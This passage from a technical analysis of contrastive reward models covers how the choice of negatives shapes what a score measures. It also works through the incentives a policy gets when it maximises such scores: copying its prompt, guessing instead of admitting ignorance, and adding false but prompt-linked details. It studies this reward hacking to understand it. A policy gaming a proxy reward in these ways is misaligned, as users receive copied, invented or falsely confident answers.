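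Woodrow and Piech found a similar preference for generic text. A teacher wrote summaries of 100 programming students, and a scorer based on the token probabilities of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model rated each summary by how well it predicted the student's code. The teacher's summary scored higher than a generic one in only 27% of comparisons, and in 18% when the code came from a later attempt. Each comparison used the same code for both summaries, so base rates cancel, and the preference for generic summaries must come from the model's estimates of p(y|x).

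## The case that the choice of negatives decides what is measured

Two developers could train reward models on the same web pages and get scores that mean different things because they chose different negatives. The ideal score compares how common a response is among the positives with how common it is among the negatives, so it depends on both. If so, there is no general answer to what a reward model trained on natural text measures. Li and colleagues argue this for their image-and-caption scorers and recommend that any paper reporting a reward model also state its training pairs.

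### One set of positives, several scores

Their Proposition 1 states the density-ratio result for their own loss:

$$s^{*}(x,y)=\frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{p(y\mid x)}{\bar q(y\mid x)}+C.$$

Here x is an image with its prompt, and q̄ is the negative sampler averaged over the positives it might start from. The natural text determines p(y|x), but the developer chooses q̄. The formula assumes that any caption that can appear as a positive can also appear as a negative, and vice versa. Li and colleagues note that their sampler breaks this assumption, so they treat the formula as describing what the loss rewards, not what their heads compute.

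The room problem shows how much depends on q̄. Suppose web pages that answer it say 16 feet or 8 feet, that a share a of the positives is correct, and that a share b of the negatives on the same problem is correct. With β = 1, the rule for careful and careless pages carries over, with b in place of the overall share, and the correct answer leads the wrong one by

$$\log\frac{a}{1-a}-\log\frac{b}{1-b}.$$

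The table keeps a at 80% and changes only the source of the negatives. The percentages are invented.

| Source of the negatives | Share of negatives correct | Lead of the correct answer (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Equally reliable web pages | 80% | 0 |
| Edited positives, with right and wrong swapped | 20% | +2.8 |
| A weak language model | 50% | +1.4 |
| A strong language model | 95% | −1.6 |

In the last row, the score favors the wrong answer. The language model's text contains fewer mistakes than the web pages do, so a mistake suggests that the text came from a web page, and the scorer can lower its loss by scoring text with mistakes higher.

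Corollary 1 covers a scorer in which only a linear layer can change and training applies a fixed quadratic penalty to its weights. Li and colleagues train heads of this form, but their optimiser, AdamW, doesn't minimise exactly this objective, so they measure where their heads end up instead of deriving it. The score is w·h, where h averages the frozen network's internal states over the response's tokens and w is the list of weights to be learned. Write d = h⁺ − h⁻ for the difference between a positive and a negative. With a simple quadratic penalty of strength λ, the best weights satisfy

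$$w^{*}=\frac{\beta}{\lambda}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\sigma(-\beta\,w^{*}\!\cdot d)\;d\big].$$

The best head therefore points along a weighted average of the differences between positives and negatives, where each pair's weight is the probability the head assigns to the wrong order. That weight is close to 0 for a pair the head ranks correctly by a wide margin, one half for a tie, and close to 1 for a pair it ranks wrongly by a wide margin.

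For example, suppose changing a colour in a caption and changing a number each move the features by one unit, but in different directions. If 90% of the negatives change the colour and 10% change the number, then with β = 1 and λ = 0.1 the head puts a weight of 1.56 on colour and 0.40 on number. The ratio is about four to one, not nine to one, because the colour pairs soon become easy and then affect the weights less. If a developer swapped the proportions, the two weights would swap too.

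Both heads would correctly rank any two captions that differ in a single detail, so they would have the same accuracy on a benchmark of such pairs. But they would disagree whenever one caption had the wrong colour and the other had the wrong number.

### Neighbouring passages from the same page

The way Fan and colleagues cut up the text affects which negatives they get, even though they don't choose them one by one. A page longer than one chunk can supply negatives for its own prefixes. If the batches keep the order of the text, the continuation from the previous chunk is the 1,024 tokens just before the prefix, and the continuation from the next chunk begins 512 tokens after the true one ends. All three continuations share a subject and a writer, so the ratio reflects only which one picks up exactly where the prefix stops.

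Local continuity still differs from quality. If a page is equally reliable throughout, a and b are equal and the correct version has no advantage, even after a careful prefix.

Negatives from the same page also never include an incorrect version of the true continuation. The passage before the room problem may solve a different problem, but it probably solves it correctly. So the model can learn that 24, 48 and 56 belong in the answer, but the comparison doesn't penalise subtracting 48 from 56.

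In their RewardBench 2 experiments, Fan and colleagues varied where passages could break and how many passages shared a batch. The table gives the gains in points, using the best result reached during training.

| Setting | Mathematics | Safety | Other subsets | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breaks only between sentences | +4.6 | +1.7 | +3.5 | +0.8 |
| Breaks anywhere, batch of 8 | +9.6 | +3.4 | +0.6 | +1.0 |
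| Breaks anywhere, batch of 16 | +10.7 | +8.3 | +7.7 | +6.7 |
| Breaks anywhere, batch of 32 | +16.1 | +5.4 | +7.4 | +7.7 |

As Fan and colleagues suggest, the loss of hard negatives from the same page could plausibly explain the gap between +0.8 and +7.7, but the sentence-aware procedure changed several things at once. It packs whole sentences from a document into blocks, discards short blocks, and splits each remaining block at the sentence boundary nearest to the desired prefix length, so prefixes and continuations also vary in length. It's unclear how many negatives came from the same page in the better run. Both sample pages that Fan and colleagues print look short enough to fit inside one chunk of 1,536 tokens, and a page that fits in one chunk provides no same-page negatives.

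The contents of the negatives don't explain the effect of batch size as easily. With random negatives, the ideal score is the same for any batch of two or more, so a bigger batch should only help the model get closer to it. Fan and colleagues point out that the number of comparisons per update grows almost with the square of the batch size.

Bigger batches also dilute the negatives from the same page. If a page fills three chunks, each chunk has two negatives from that page, out of seven in a batch of 8 or 31 in a batch of 32. If a high share of hard negatives mattered most, the smaller batch should have done better than it did. Dilution may do little harm, though, since negatives that are easy to reject barely affect the gradient. Shuffling the chunks before batching, with everything else unchanged, would show how much the neighbouring passages contribute.

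### Copies with one fact changed

Editing the positive itself can produce a comparison that web pages lack, between a sound answer and a faulty one on the same subject. Li and colleagues build their negatives this way from web captions, without a language model. In their 15,000-pair set, half of the negatives replace a colour, number, size or spatial word with a similar but incorrect one, and another 15% swap such attributes more widely. A further 17% end with the tail of another caption, and 10% have their sentences shuffled, with some dropped. The remaining 8% are captions of other images. Building their 22,000-pair set took ten seconds on one processor core.

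The argument for this sampler doesn't need perfect captions. Take a fixed topic, let η be the share of originals that are correct, and suppose the edit always turns a correct version into an incorrect one and the reverse. The correct version is then the positive in a share η of the comparisons. If Δ is its lead, the loss is

$$\eta\,\log\big(1+e^{-\Delta}\big)+(1-\eta)\,\log\big(1+e^{\Delta}\big),$$

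which is lowest when σ(Δ) = η, or

$$\Delta^{*}=\log\frac{\eta}{1-\eta}.$$

The correct version scores higher as long as more than half of the originals are correct. Its lead is 1.4 nats with η = 0.8 and 2.9 with η = 0.95. (The lead of 2.8 in the earlier table is for positives and negatives drawn independently, while here each original is compared only with its own edited copy.) With real edits, changing the colour in a caption that already had the colour wrong usually gives another wrong caption, so such pairs teach the model little about correctness either way.

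The heads trained on these edits do well on benchmarks, especially on hallucination. The head on a frozen 32-billion-parameter network scored 72.4% on VL-RewardBench, compared with a published 65.8% for GPT-4o. Li and colleagues also compared the edits with RLAIF-V, a set of preference pairs with AI labels, using 15,000 pairs of each and the 2B network. On the hallucination part of VL-RewardBench, the edits gave 76.9% to 78.1% and RLAIF-V gave 73.7%, although RLAIF-V was built for hallucination. However, the captions are 2.4 times as long as the RLAIF-V responses, so the edits provided more text. The advantage may be limited to frozen networks. Training the whole network on RLAIF-V raised accuracy on five categories of Multimodal RewardBench from 54.4% to 61.3%, above the 57.4% to 58.4% of the heads trained on edits.

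Making the edits more obvious had surprisingly little effect on benchmark accuracy. When every colour, number and spatial word in the caption was changed, an average of about 14 edits, accuracy on the training task rose from 82% to 99.6%, but overall accuracy on both benchmarks changed by no more than 0.8 points.

The ideal score depends only on how much a response looks like an original rather than an edited copy, not on how wrong it is. That works when a benchmark's wrong responses resemble edited captions, but less well on 16 captions that one policy wrote for the same image, since none is an edited copy of another. On those captions, the heads did no better than accepting the policy's single default caption, even though they ranked an original above a copy with one planted error at least 93% of the time.

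### Text that a language model wrote

For web text, one could get harder negatives by having a language model continue each prefix. These negatives would be on topic and include real mistakes. But the ideal score would become the log ratio of the web's probability to the model's, so anything more likely in web text than in the model's writing would raise it. For example, the sample page about the room asks readers to report mistakes in the problem. A model asked for the answer would rarely write that, so the request would raise the page's score.

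Li and colleagues tried the equivalent with captions, training a 2B head to score a human caption above the policy's caption of the same image. It was right on 36.0% of the pairs in Multimodal RewardBench, where guessing gives 50%. When it chose among 16 captions, its picks had more hallucinations than random picks, on both sets of prompts and with both generators. They conclude that the head had learned to tell a human author from a model, which makes it do worse than chance when models wrote both responses.

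Reversing the sign of that score would give about 64%, well above the untrained log-likelihood judge's 56.3%. So a scorer that simply preferred machine-like text would do fairly well on this benchmark. Length could explain some of the effect, because the web captions average 150 words and the policy wrote about 245 words per caption on another set of images.

A second head shows that the problem was the contrast between positives and negatives, not the use of model-written text. It was trained with the policy's own captions as positives and edited copies of them as negatives, so both had the same author and authorship could not distinguish them. It scored 68.9%, about the same as a head trained on edited human captions.

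### Text from different policies

Dou and colleagues use authorship on purpose. Their method, POLAR, gives the reward model a prompt, a reference response and a candidate response. In pre-training, one policy writes two responses and another policy writes a third. The reward model learns to score the pair from the same policy above the pair from different policies:

$$L=-\log\sigma\big(r(x,a_1,a_2)-r(x,a_1,b_1)\big).$$

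The responses a₁ and a₂ come from the first policy and b₁ from the second. The pool contains 184 policies, including 78 training checkpoints of a single model. The 7-billion-parameter reward model was trained on 3.6 trillion tokens of their output.

The density-ratio argument applies here too. All three responses answer the same prompt, so their shared topic cancels out of the ratio. The ideal score is approximately the PMI between the reference and the candidate, given the prompt, which measures how strongly the reference indicates that the same policy wrote the candidate. The score therefore tracks quality only when the reference is good, and if the reference came from a weak model, the ideal score would be higher for other answers from that model.

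The preference tests fit this reading. Dou and colleagues gave the reward model the best of three ranked responses as a reference and asked it to choose between the other two. After pre-training alone, the 1.8-billion-parameter model was right 66.3% of the time, barely more than the 65.5% achieved by comparing text similarity with an OpenAI embedding model. Fine-tuning on 150,000 human-ranked examples raised its accuracy to 74.0%. Dou and colleagues conclude that the model needs human judgements to turn its knowledge of policies into preferences.

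The finished model's scores still seem to depend partly on how close an answer is to the reference. In one example, the question was how many times the letter r occurs in "strawberry", and the reference was one sentence giving 3. The 7B version scored a reworded correct sentence at −1.3, a correct answer that first spelled out the word at −6.5, and a one-sentence wrong answer at −9.5. The scores in this example depend on both the correctness and the form of the answer.

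Training with POLAR raised Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's average score over 20 benchmarks from 47.4 to 56.3, compared with 49.6 when the reward came from a 72-billion-parameter model trained on preferences. But the references in this training came from strong models such as GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, and the human rankings also contributed. A control that uses the same references and human rankings but omits the pre-training stage shows what learning to distinguish policies added. The policy in this control is InternLM3-8B-Instruct, which started at 56.5.

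| Reward model | Preference accuracy, 1.8B | Preference accuracy, 7B | Policy's average, 1.8B | Policy's average, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| POLAR | 74.0 | 76.3 | 62.6 | 63.2 |
| Without pre-training | 72.6 | 76.5 | 59.5 | 60.8 |

Pre-training barely changed preference accuracy and raised the trained policy's score by 2.4 to 3.1 points. This gain is useful, but it accounts for about half of the improvement with the smaller reward model and about a third with the larger one.

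### The policy's own mistakes

If a developer wants to choose among one policy's answers, the most direct negatives are that policy's wrong answers to the same prompt, with its right answers as positives. By Bayes' rule, the ratio then becomes

$$\log\frac{p(y\mid x,\text{right})}{p(y\mid x,\text{wrong})}=\log\frac{P(\text{right}\mid x,y)}{P(\text{wrong}\mid x,y)}+\text{a constant for each prompt}.$$

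The ideal score now rises with the probability that the answer is right, so it measures quality to the extent that the label "right" does. Raw text doesn't include this label, so it has to come from another source.

Li and colleagues used simple automatic checks. For questions, a program compared each answer with the known correct one. For captions, they used CHAIR, which looks for objects that the caption mentions but the image doesn't contain. This gave 3,462 pairs, 70% of them from questions. The next table compares ways of choosing one of 16 captions, averaged over the two sets of prompts and two generators. Lower values are better.

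| Choice of caption | Captions that mention an absent object |
|---|---|
| Policy's default caption, no selection | 37.1% |
| Random choice | 39.1% |
| Head trained on human against model captions | 42.3% |
| Head trained on edited captions, 8B | 39.7% |
| Head trained on the policy's verified errors | 32.1% |
| Best available caption | 7.7% |

The head trained on verified errors reduced hallucination by 5.1 points relative to the default caption (95% confidence interval 3.1 to 7.1). A version trained without one of the two prompt sets still reduced it by 4.1 points on that set. No other head in the table beat the default caption. CHAIR supplied both the training labels and the final measurement, so the result shows only that captions mentioned fewer absent objects, not that they were more accurate in general. A head could achieve some of this reduction by preferring captions that mention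 fewer objects overall.

The same head did worse as a judge of other models' responses. On VL-RewardBench it scored 61.5%, while the 2B head trained on edited captions scored 67.9%. Li and colleagues attribute this to the benchmark's pairs, which contain other models' errors and resemble edited captions more closely. But the trade-off isn't inevitable. On reasoning in Multimodal RewardBench 2, the head trained on verified errors scored slightly higher, 54.0% to 53.3%. A 4B head trained first on edits and then on verified errors gained a point on VL-RewardBench.

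### Two heads that tie on a benchmark

The samplers so far differ in many ways, so Li and colleagues also compared two heads trained on the same kinds of edits. They used CLIP, an older model that scores how well a caption matches an image, to rank their pairs by how much the edit lowered the score. They trained one 2B head on the quarter of pairs with the largest drops and the other on the quarter with the smallest, 15,000 pairs each.

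| Accuracy | Smallest drops | Largest drops |
|---|---|---|
| Multimodal RewardBench, five categories | 59.7 | 60.3 |
| VL-RewardBench, hallucination | 72.0 | 78.4 |
| VL-RewardBench, reasoning | 63.4 | 56.8 |

The heads score about the same in the first row, but they differ by 6.4 points in judging hallucination, or about 48 of 749 pairs, and by about as much in the other direction on reasoning. The hallucination gap is too large to be explained by the choice of test pairs. The reasoning gap is less certain because it is based on only 317 pairs. Each head comes from a single training run.

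The experiment may compare early edits with late ones, rather than visible errors with subtle ones as the names of the two sets suggest. CLIP reads only the first 77 tokens of a caption. In 43% of the pairs the edit comes after that point, so the drop is exactly zero, and all of the "smallest drops" come from these pairs. Either way, changing the negatives changed what the head measured, and this was not visible in the main benchmark score.

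### What the network itself contributes

The main difficulty for the claim that the negatives decide everything is that the same negatives can give different scores on different networks. Li and colleagues found that the correlation between a head's score and the length of the response was −0.57 on the 2B network and +0.44 on the 8B network. This length artefact put one head at 99.8% and the other at 18.7% on the safety and bias pairs. Repeating a shorter version of the training with eight random seeds kept the two sizes in the same order, at 96.7% and 56.9%, so the gap wasn't due to an unlucky run. The scores don't follow a steady trend with size either, since the 4B head scored 95.1% and the 32B head 74.2%.

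Corollary 1 helps explain how this can happen. About two thirds of the negatives are exactly as long as their positives, so those comparisons provide no information about length. But the loss also compares each true caption with the altered captions of other images, which can be longer or shorter. These length differences need not cancel once the head weights them by its errors, which depend on the network's features. Human labels don't solve the problem either. *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-Based Reward Learning* lists wordiness among the features that reward models exploit when they learn from human preferences.

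The features also limit what a linear head can learn from any sampler. If changing 16 to 8 leaves the internal states almost the same, then d is close to zero and the head can't separate the two answers, whatever the negatives are. On the 4B network, reading the features six layers below the top instead of at the last layer raised accuracy on five categories of Multimodal RewardBench from 57.5% to 63.3%, with the same training pairs. Changes to the loss, the number of pairs, their order or the mix of edits changed the benchmark score by at most 1.4 points.

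The negatives seem to matter most when they change in kind. Replacing edited captions with model-written ones lowered one head's score from about 68% to 36%, a far larger effect than any choice of layer had. Among negatives of roughly the same kind, the choice of network often matters more than the choice of negatives. The text results look similar, since scores on RewardBench 2 also depended heavily on the backbone.

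Fan and colleagues train the whole network, so fixed features don't limit their models in the same way. But their negatives rarely include a wrong solution to the problem in the prefix, so any ability their models have to tell a correct solution from a plausible wrong one probably came mostly from the pretrained network.

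## What a policy would gain by maximising the score

If the score were exactly the pointwise mutual information (PMI) between prompt and response, a policy trained to maximise it would repeat its prompts. A KL penalty would prevent this only if it were far stronger than the one Fan and colleagues used. Real reward models differ from exact PMI in ways that make wholesale copying less likely, but weaker forms of the same incentive probably remain, such as a higher score for adding specific details whether or not they are true.

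### The best policy under a KL penalty

Without a penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring response to each prompt. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, call this distribution collapse. They point out that it would happen even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly, because the objective does not reward variety.

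With a penalty, the policy π maximises J(π), its average score minus λ times its KL divergence from π_ref.

To find the maximum, define a new distribution that multiplies each of the reference model's probabilities by an exponential of the score:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{s(x,y)/\lambda}.$$

Z(x) is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. Solving for the score gives s = λ log(π\*/π_ref) + λ log Z. When this replaces s in the objective, π_ref cancels and leaves

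$$J(\pi)=\lambda\log Z(x)-\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*),$$

an identity that *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) also states. The policy can't change Z(x), and the KL divergence is zero if π equals π\* and positive otherwise, so π\* is the only best policy. The free offset φ(x) in the score multiplies every response's weight by the same factor and has no effect.

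For two responses a and b, Z(x) cancels as well:

$$\frac{\pi^*(a\mid x)}{\pi^*(b\mid x)}=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(b\mid x)}\;e^{(s(x,a)-s(x,b))/\lambda}.$$

*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) uses this ratio to explain why reinforcement learning makes a model's outputs less varied. The ratio between two outputs' probabilities grows exponentially with the difference in their scores. With λ = 0.1, a score lead of 1 multiplies the odds by e¹⁰, or about 22,000.

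### Putting the PMI into the formula

Suppose the policy starts as a perfect model of natural text, so that π_ref(y|x) is p(y|x), and the score is the PMI. The best policy is then

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\frac{p(y\mid x)^{\,1+1/\lambda}}{p(y)^{\,1/\lambda}}.$$

A policy that maximises the score favours responses that are likely after the given prompt and unlikely after others. In the earlier corpus with two prompts and three responses, the stock phrase follows prompt 1 half the time and response 1 follows it 40% of the time. With λ = 1, the best policy for prompt 1 gives the stock phrase a probability of 42% and response 1 a probability of 54%. With λ = 0.1, these probabilities are 1% and 99%.

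By Bayes' rule, the same formula equals p(y) · p(x|y)^(1+1/λ), up to a constant factor. For an ordinary language model, the exponent would be 1. The best policy therefore counts the prompt as evidence 1 + 1/λ times, which is eleven times when λ = 0.1. This fits Korbak and colleagues' general view of KL-penalised training as Bayesian updating, with the reference model as the prior and the reward as the evidence.

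Overreacting to the prompt can be useful, and developers of image generators deliberately make their models do it. *Toward Guidance-Free AR Visual Generation via Condition Contrastive Alignment* (Chen, Su and colleagues, 2024) discusses classifier-free guidance, which combines a generator's predictions with and without the caption. Its target is the distribution above, with a "guidance scale" in place of 1/λ. A moderate scale usually gives better but less varied images. Chen, Su and colleagues also prove that training on matched and mismatched pairs teaches the log ratio, and they use this to fine-tune a generator towards the target directly. *Diff-Instruct++* (2024) instead starts from KL-penalised training with the log ratio as the reward, and obtains guidance as the result.

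If the negatives were instead the reference model's own responses, π_ref would cancel out of the general formula at λ = 1 and the best policy would be exactly p(y|x), so the model would learn to write like the web pages, including their mistakes. With a smaller λ, it would exaggerate whatever distinguishes the web pages from the reference model's writing.

### Copying the prompt

The probabilities for a 100-token prompt might look like this, in nats. The numbers are invented.

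| Response | log p(y\|x) | log p(y) | PMI |
|---|---|---|---|
| A copy of the prompt | −15 | −300 | 285 |
| An ordinary 100-token continuation | −270 | −300 | 30 |

The copy has a probability of about 3 in 10 million. Any one ordinary continuation is far less likely, because there are so many of them.

Hardly any response could score higher than the copy. A prompt and a response can't occur together more often than the response occurs at all, so p(x, y) ≤ p(y), and therefore

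$$\text{PMI}(x,y)=\log\frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)}\;\le\;-\log p(x).$$

A response reaches this limit if a reader could infer the prompt from it with certainty. If the prompt's text is about as rare at the start of a passage as it is in a continuation, the limit here is 300 nats, and the copy is within 15 nats of it. Anything the policy writes after the copy, including a correct answer, can add at most those 15 nats.

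The limit may also explain why guidance is less risky for images. If a generator works from 1,000 equally common class labels, no image can have a PMI above log 1,000, or 6.9 nats. A long text prompt allows much larger scores.

To see when the penalty prevents copying, compare the copy with all the ordinary continuations together. Their total probability under the reference model is close to 1, and suppose each of them scores 30. Under the best policy, the odds of a copy are then

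$$\frac{e^{-15}\,e^{285/\lambda}}{e^{30/\lambda}}=e^{\,255/\lambda-15}.$$

Copying wins whenever λ is below 255/15 = 17. Fan and colleagues used 0.1.

This calculation uses the ideal score, but Fan and colleagues' models don't produce scores of 285. With the centring penalty, the gap between true continuations and unrelated text is about 4. If a copy scores only 2 higher than ordinary answers, the odds of copying become e^(2/λ − 15), and copying is more likely than an ordinary answer only when λ is below about 0.13.

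| λ | Share of copies, lead of 255 | Share of copies, lead of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10% | under 0.001% |
| 15 | 88% | under 0.001% |
| 0.2 | 100% | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | 100% | 99.3% |

So even a modest lead would be enough at λ = 0.1, but doubling the penalty would prevent it. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) gives a general version of this result. If a strategy starts with a share ν of the reference model's outputs and scores at least Δ higher than every alternative, it ends with a share of at least ν/(ν + (1 − ν)e^(−Δ/λ)). For a strategy as rare as the copy to reach 99%, Δ must be about 20 times λ.

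Whether a trained reward model favours copies of the prefix depends on how it generalises. A web page rarely repeats its first 512 tokens in the next 1,024, so the training data contains almost no copies, either as positives or as negatives. True continuations share more names, numbers and terms with their prefix than unrelated text does, and a network that learned to count these overlaps would give a copy a very high score. A network that learned to detect whether the text moves on from where the prefix stopped might give a copy a low score, in which case no value of λ would favour copying. Counting overlaps seems more likely after a short training run, but this is a guess.

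When Fan and colleagues train their policies, they divide the scores in each group of eight answers by the group's standard deviation. If seven answers have the same score and the eighth is a copy with a higher one, the copy then leads by about 3, whether its original lead was 2 or 255. This still exceeds the threshold of 1.5 at λ = 0.1.

More importantly, a policy can only learn from answers it writes. GSM8K and MATH each have about 7,500 training problems. Eight answers per problem in each of five epochs make about 300,000 answers, and at a rate of 3 in 10 million, the expected number of full copies is 0.09. So the policy would probably never discover full copying in one step. It could learn it gradually, because many solutions already restate part of the question, and each restated phrase would raise the score a little.

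Best-of-N selection is safer in this respect. It can't make any response more than N times as likely as before, so with N = 32 a full copy would appear at most once in about 100,000 prompts.

### Details, true and false

A policy can also raise its PMI by adding details that link the response to the prompt. By the split used earlier for length, a detail d added to a main part u contributes log p(d|x, u) − log p(d|u). If the parts are independent, this simplifies to

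$$\log\frac{p(d\mid x)}{p(d)}.$$

The table applies this to the room problem, using invented probabilities and a version of the prompt that gives the owner's name. The floor's diagonal is √(24² + 48²), or about 53.7 feet.

| Detail | Probability after the prompt | Overall probability | Added to the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The owner's rare surname | 1 in 10 | 1 in 1 million | +11.5 |
| "The floor's diagonal is 53.7 feet" (true) | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100,000 | +6.9 |
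| "The floor's diagonal is 52 feet" (false) | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1 million | +6.9 |
| "A heron is standing on the roof" | 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 1 billion | 0 |

The heron adds nothing despite being by far the rarest detail, because the prompt doesn't make it any more likely. The surname adds the most, although it contributes nothing to the solution. The true and false lengths add the same amount, since the prompt makes each of them 1,000 times as likely. (This leaves aside any tendency to match the reliability of the prompt.)

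When a true and a false detail score equally, the best policy keeps the reference model's ratio between them, ten to one here, but makes both much more frequent. Suppose an answer contains the true length, the false length or neither. With λ = 1, the true length rises from 1% of answers to 83%, and the false one from 0.1% to 8%. A reader would see more correct information but also about 80 times as many false statements. With best-of-32 selection, the false length could appear in at most 3.2% of answers.

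The assumption of independence exaggerates the gain from adding details. Once a response has mentioned a floor of 24 by 48 feet, the length of the diagonal is no longer surprising, so p(d|u) is much higher than p(d) and the detail adds less. The total also can't exceed −log p(x). The first few details that identify the prompt therefore bring most of the gain, and a policy would gain little by adding a tenth.

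### Stock phrases and admissions of ignorance

*Intrinsic Mutual Information as a Modulator for Preference Optimization* (2026) uses PMI to adjust how a model learns from preference pairs. It calls the probability of a response without its prompt the response's "prior popularity". Subtracting this popularity discourages empty phrases such as "Great question!"

But some common responses are useful, and the subtraction limits their score. Since p(y|x) can't exceed 1, the PMI can't exceed −log p(y). If "I don't know" makes up 5% of all responses, it can score at most 3.0 nats, even after a question that nobody could answer.

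Suppose that after one such question, 90% of writers say they don't know, and the other 10% guess, with their guesses spread evenly over 100 specific answers. Each of these answers has a probability of 1 in 1,000 after this question and 1 in 100 million overall.

| Response | Probability after the question | PMI | Share under the best policy, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I don't know" | 90% | 2.9 | 0.2% |
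| One of the 100 guesses | 10% in total | 11.5 each | 99.8% in total |

The policy starts out admitting ignorance nine times in ten and ends up almost always guessing. It guesses more than half the time for any λ below about 3.9. The same problem would affect requests for clarification and standard warnings to see a doctor.

The size of the effect depends on the training corpus, because p(y) is the probability of a response in that corpus, not among a chatbot's replies. People seldom publish web pages saying they don't know the answer to a mathematics problem, so "I don't know" may be rare in FineMath. Its ceiling would then be higher than in this example, but its probability after the prompt would probably be low too, so the score could be higher or lower.

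### Rare wording

A rare word can raise the score more than a common one can, but it does so only when it is seldom used outside the prompt's subject. Replacing "while" with "whilst" gains nothing if the prompt doesn't affect the choice between them.

For instance, suppose 40% of solutions to the room problem use "diagonal" and 4% use "space diagonal". If "diagonal" occurs in 1% of all continuations and "space diagonal" in 0.001%, their scores are 3.7 and 8.3 nats. With λ = 1, the best policy reverses the original ratio and uses "space diagonal" ten times as often as "diagonal". The rarer term is also more precise, so a reader might welcome the change. But in an answer for a ten-year-old, the same objective would replace familiar words with technical ones.

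Estimation errors could make the pull stronger. In a corpus of about 7,200 chunks, a word that occurs in only one continuation appears 7,200 times as common after that prefix as it is overall. This looks like a PMI of 8.9 nats, even though the pairing could easily be a coincidence. A reward model trained briefly with a score penalty probably won't learn most of these coincidences, but a policy optimised for high scores will tend to find the ones it did learn.

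### The best policies for predictability and quality

If the score measured contextual predictability, log p(y|x), the best policy would be

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\;\propto\;p(y\mid x)^{\,1+1/\lambda}.$$

This shifts probability towards responses that were already likely, as if the model sampled whole responses at a temperature of λ/(1 + λ). If the score instead measured quality, giving 1 to a correct and useful response and 0 to any other, the best policy would multiply the probability of every good response by e^(1/λ) and then rescale all probabilities to sum to 1.

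The next table shows all three scores for the four responses to the room problem from the beginning, using the same invented probabilities and λ = 0.25. It ignores all other responses.

| Response | Before training | PMI | Predictability | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 12% | 0% | 0% | 88% |
| Wrong answer on the topic | 25% | 0% | 1% | 3% |
| Stock phrase | 62% | 0% | 99% | 8% |
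| Repetition of the prompt | 1% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

With a strong penalty, the three policies would stay close to the starting point and be hard to tell apart. As the penalty weakens, each would concentrate on a different response.

Predictability also rewards copying over ordinary text. In the 100-token example, the copy and the ordinary continuation have the same p(y), so the copy leads by 255 nats on both predictability and PMI, and it beats ordinary text on both when λ is below 17. Maximising predictability leads to a different output only because a short stock phrase scores even higher than the copy. A phrase with a probability of 1 in 20 has a log-probability of −3, compared with −15 for the copy.

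The two scores also favour different wording. Li and colleagues edited captions while keeping them true, then checked which version each scorer rated higher. The log-likelihood judge rated the original higher 91% of the time, while their trained heads did so 51% of the time with the 2B network and 29% with the 8B one. A policy trained on the judge's score could therefore gain by switching to more expected phrasing without becoming more accurate.

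A quality score gives a policy no reason to copy, guess or add false details, but it doesn't encourage variety either. GX-Chen and colleagues point out that two equally good answers keep the probability ratio they had in the reference model, however small λ is. *SAGE* (2026) similarly describes 0-or-1 rewards as strengthening the kinds of solution a model already prefers, while rare ones remain suppressed. GX-Chen and colleagues propose giving good but rare answers a higher reward. The PMI can also make an unusual solution more common if it rarely appears in response to other prompts, but it would do the same for an equally unusual mistake.

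## What happened when systems were optimised for contrastive scores

Since 2015, researchers have optimised chatbots, image captioners and story generators for scores close to the PMI, and most of the results fit the predictions. Choosing among a small number of candidates usually made outputs more specific, while training a policy on the score often made it copy its input or write broken text. Most of these systems are much older and simpler than today's language models. For reward models trained on web text, the published results cover the accuracy of the chosen answers but not what those answers looked like.

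### More specific replies under mild pressure

Neural chatbots of the mid-2010s gave dull answers. In *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models*, Li, Galley and colleagues (2015) trained a recurrent network on film subtitles and found that four stock sentences, such as "I don't know" and "Oh my god", made up 32% of its replies. Maximising predictability should produce stock replies like these, and the network always chose the most predictable reply, the one with the highest log p(y|x).

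They instead chose the reply with the highest value of

$$\log p(y\mid x)-\mu\,\log p(y),$$

where μ sets the penalty on common replies. With μ = 1 this is the PMI, and a smaller μ has the same effect as a KL penalty. Taking the logarithm of the earlier formula for the best policy under a PMI reward and dividing by 1 + 1/λ gives this expression with μ = 1/(1 + λ), apart from a constant. So this method picks the reply that a fully trained policy would consider most likely, without training one.

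Li, Galley and colleagues computed the score either by subtracting a language model's log p(y) while searching for a reply, or by generating a list of candidate replies and then reranking it with a second network that predicts the message from the reply. In the table, BLEU measures overlap with replies that people wrote, and "distinct pairs" is the number of different word pairs divided by the total number of words.

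| Method | BLEU, Twitter | Distinct pairs, Twitter | BLEU, subtitles | Distinct pairs, subtitles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most probable reply | 4.31 | 10.7% | 1.28 | 1.4% |
| Subtracting log p(y) | 4.86 | 17.5% | 1.74 | 6.6% |
| Reranking a list | 5.22 | 27.0% | 1.44 | 3.0% |

Both methods made the replies more varied and closer to what people wrote. Human judges also preferred the reranked Twitter replies to the most probable ones, but they were instructed to favour specific replies, so this comparison partly measured specificity.

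The examples show the predicted shift from answers like "I don't know" to guesses. For the question "How old are you?", the original network ranked "I don't know" first. After the subtraction, the candidates included "Twenty-eight", "Twenty-four" and "Long". The numbers are guesses because a chatbot has no age.

Subtracting log p(y) also produced ungrammatical replies, because it penalises fluent text as well as dull text. In theory this shouldn't happen when μ is below 1, since bad grammar should lower log p(y|x) by more than the subtraction adds back. But the network gave some ungrammatical replies too high a probability, and the search found them. Li, Galley and colleagues avoided this by penalising only the first few words of each reply. Reranking was less affected because the candidates were already mostly grammatical.

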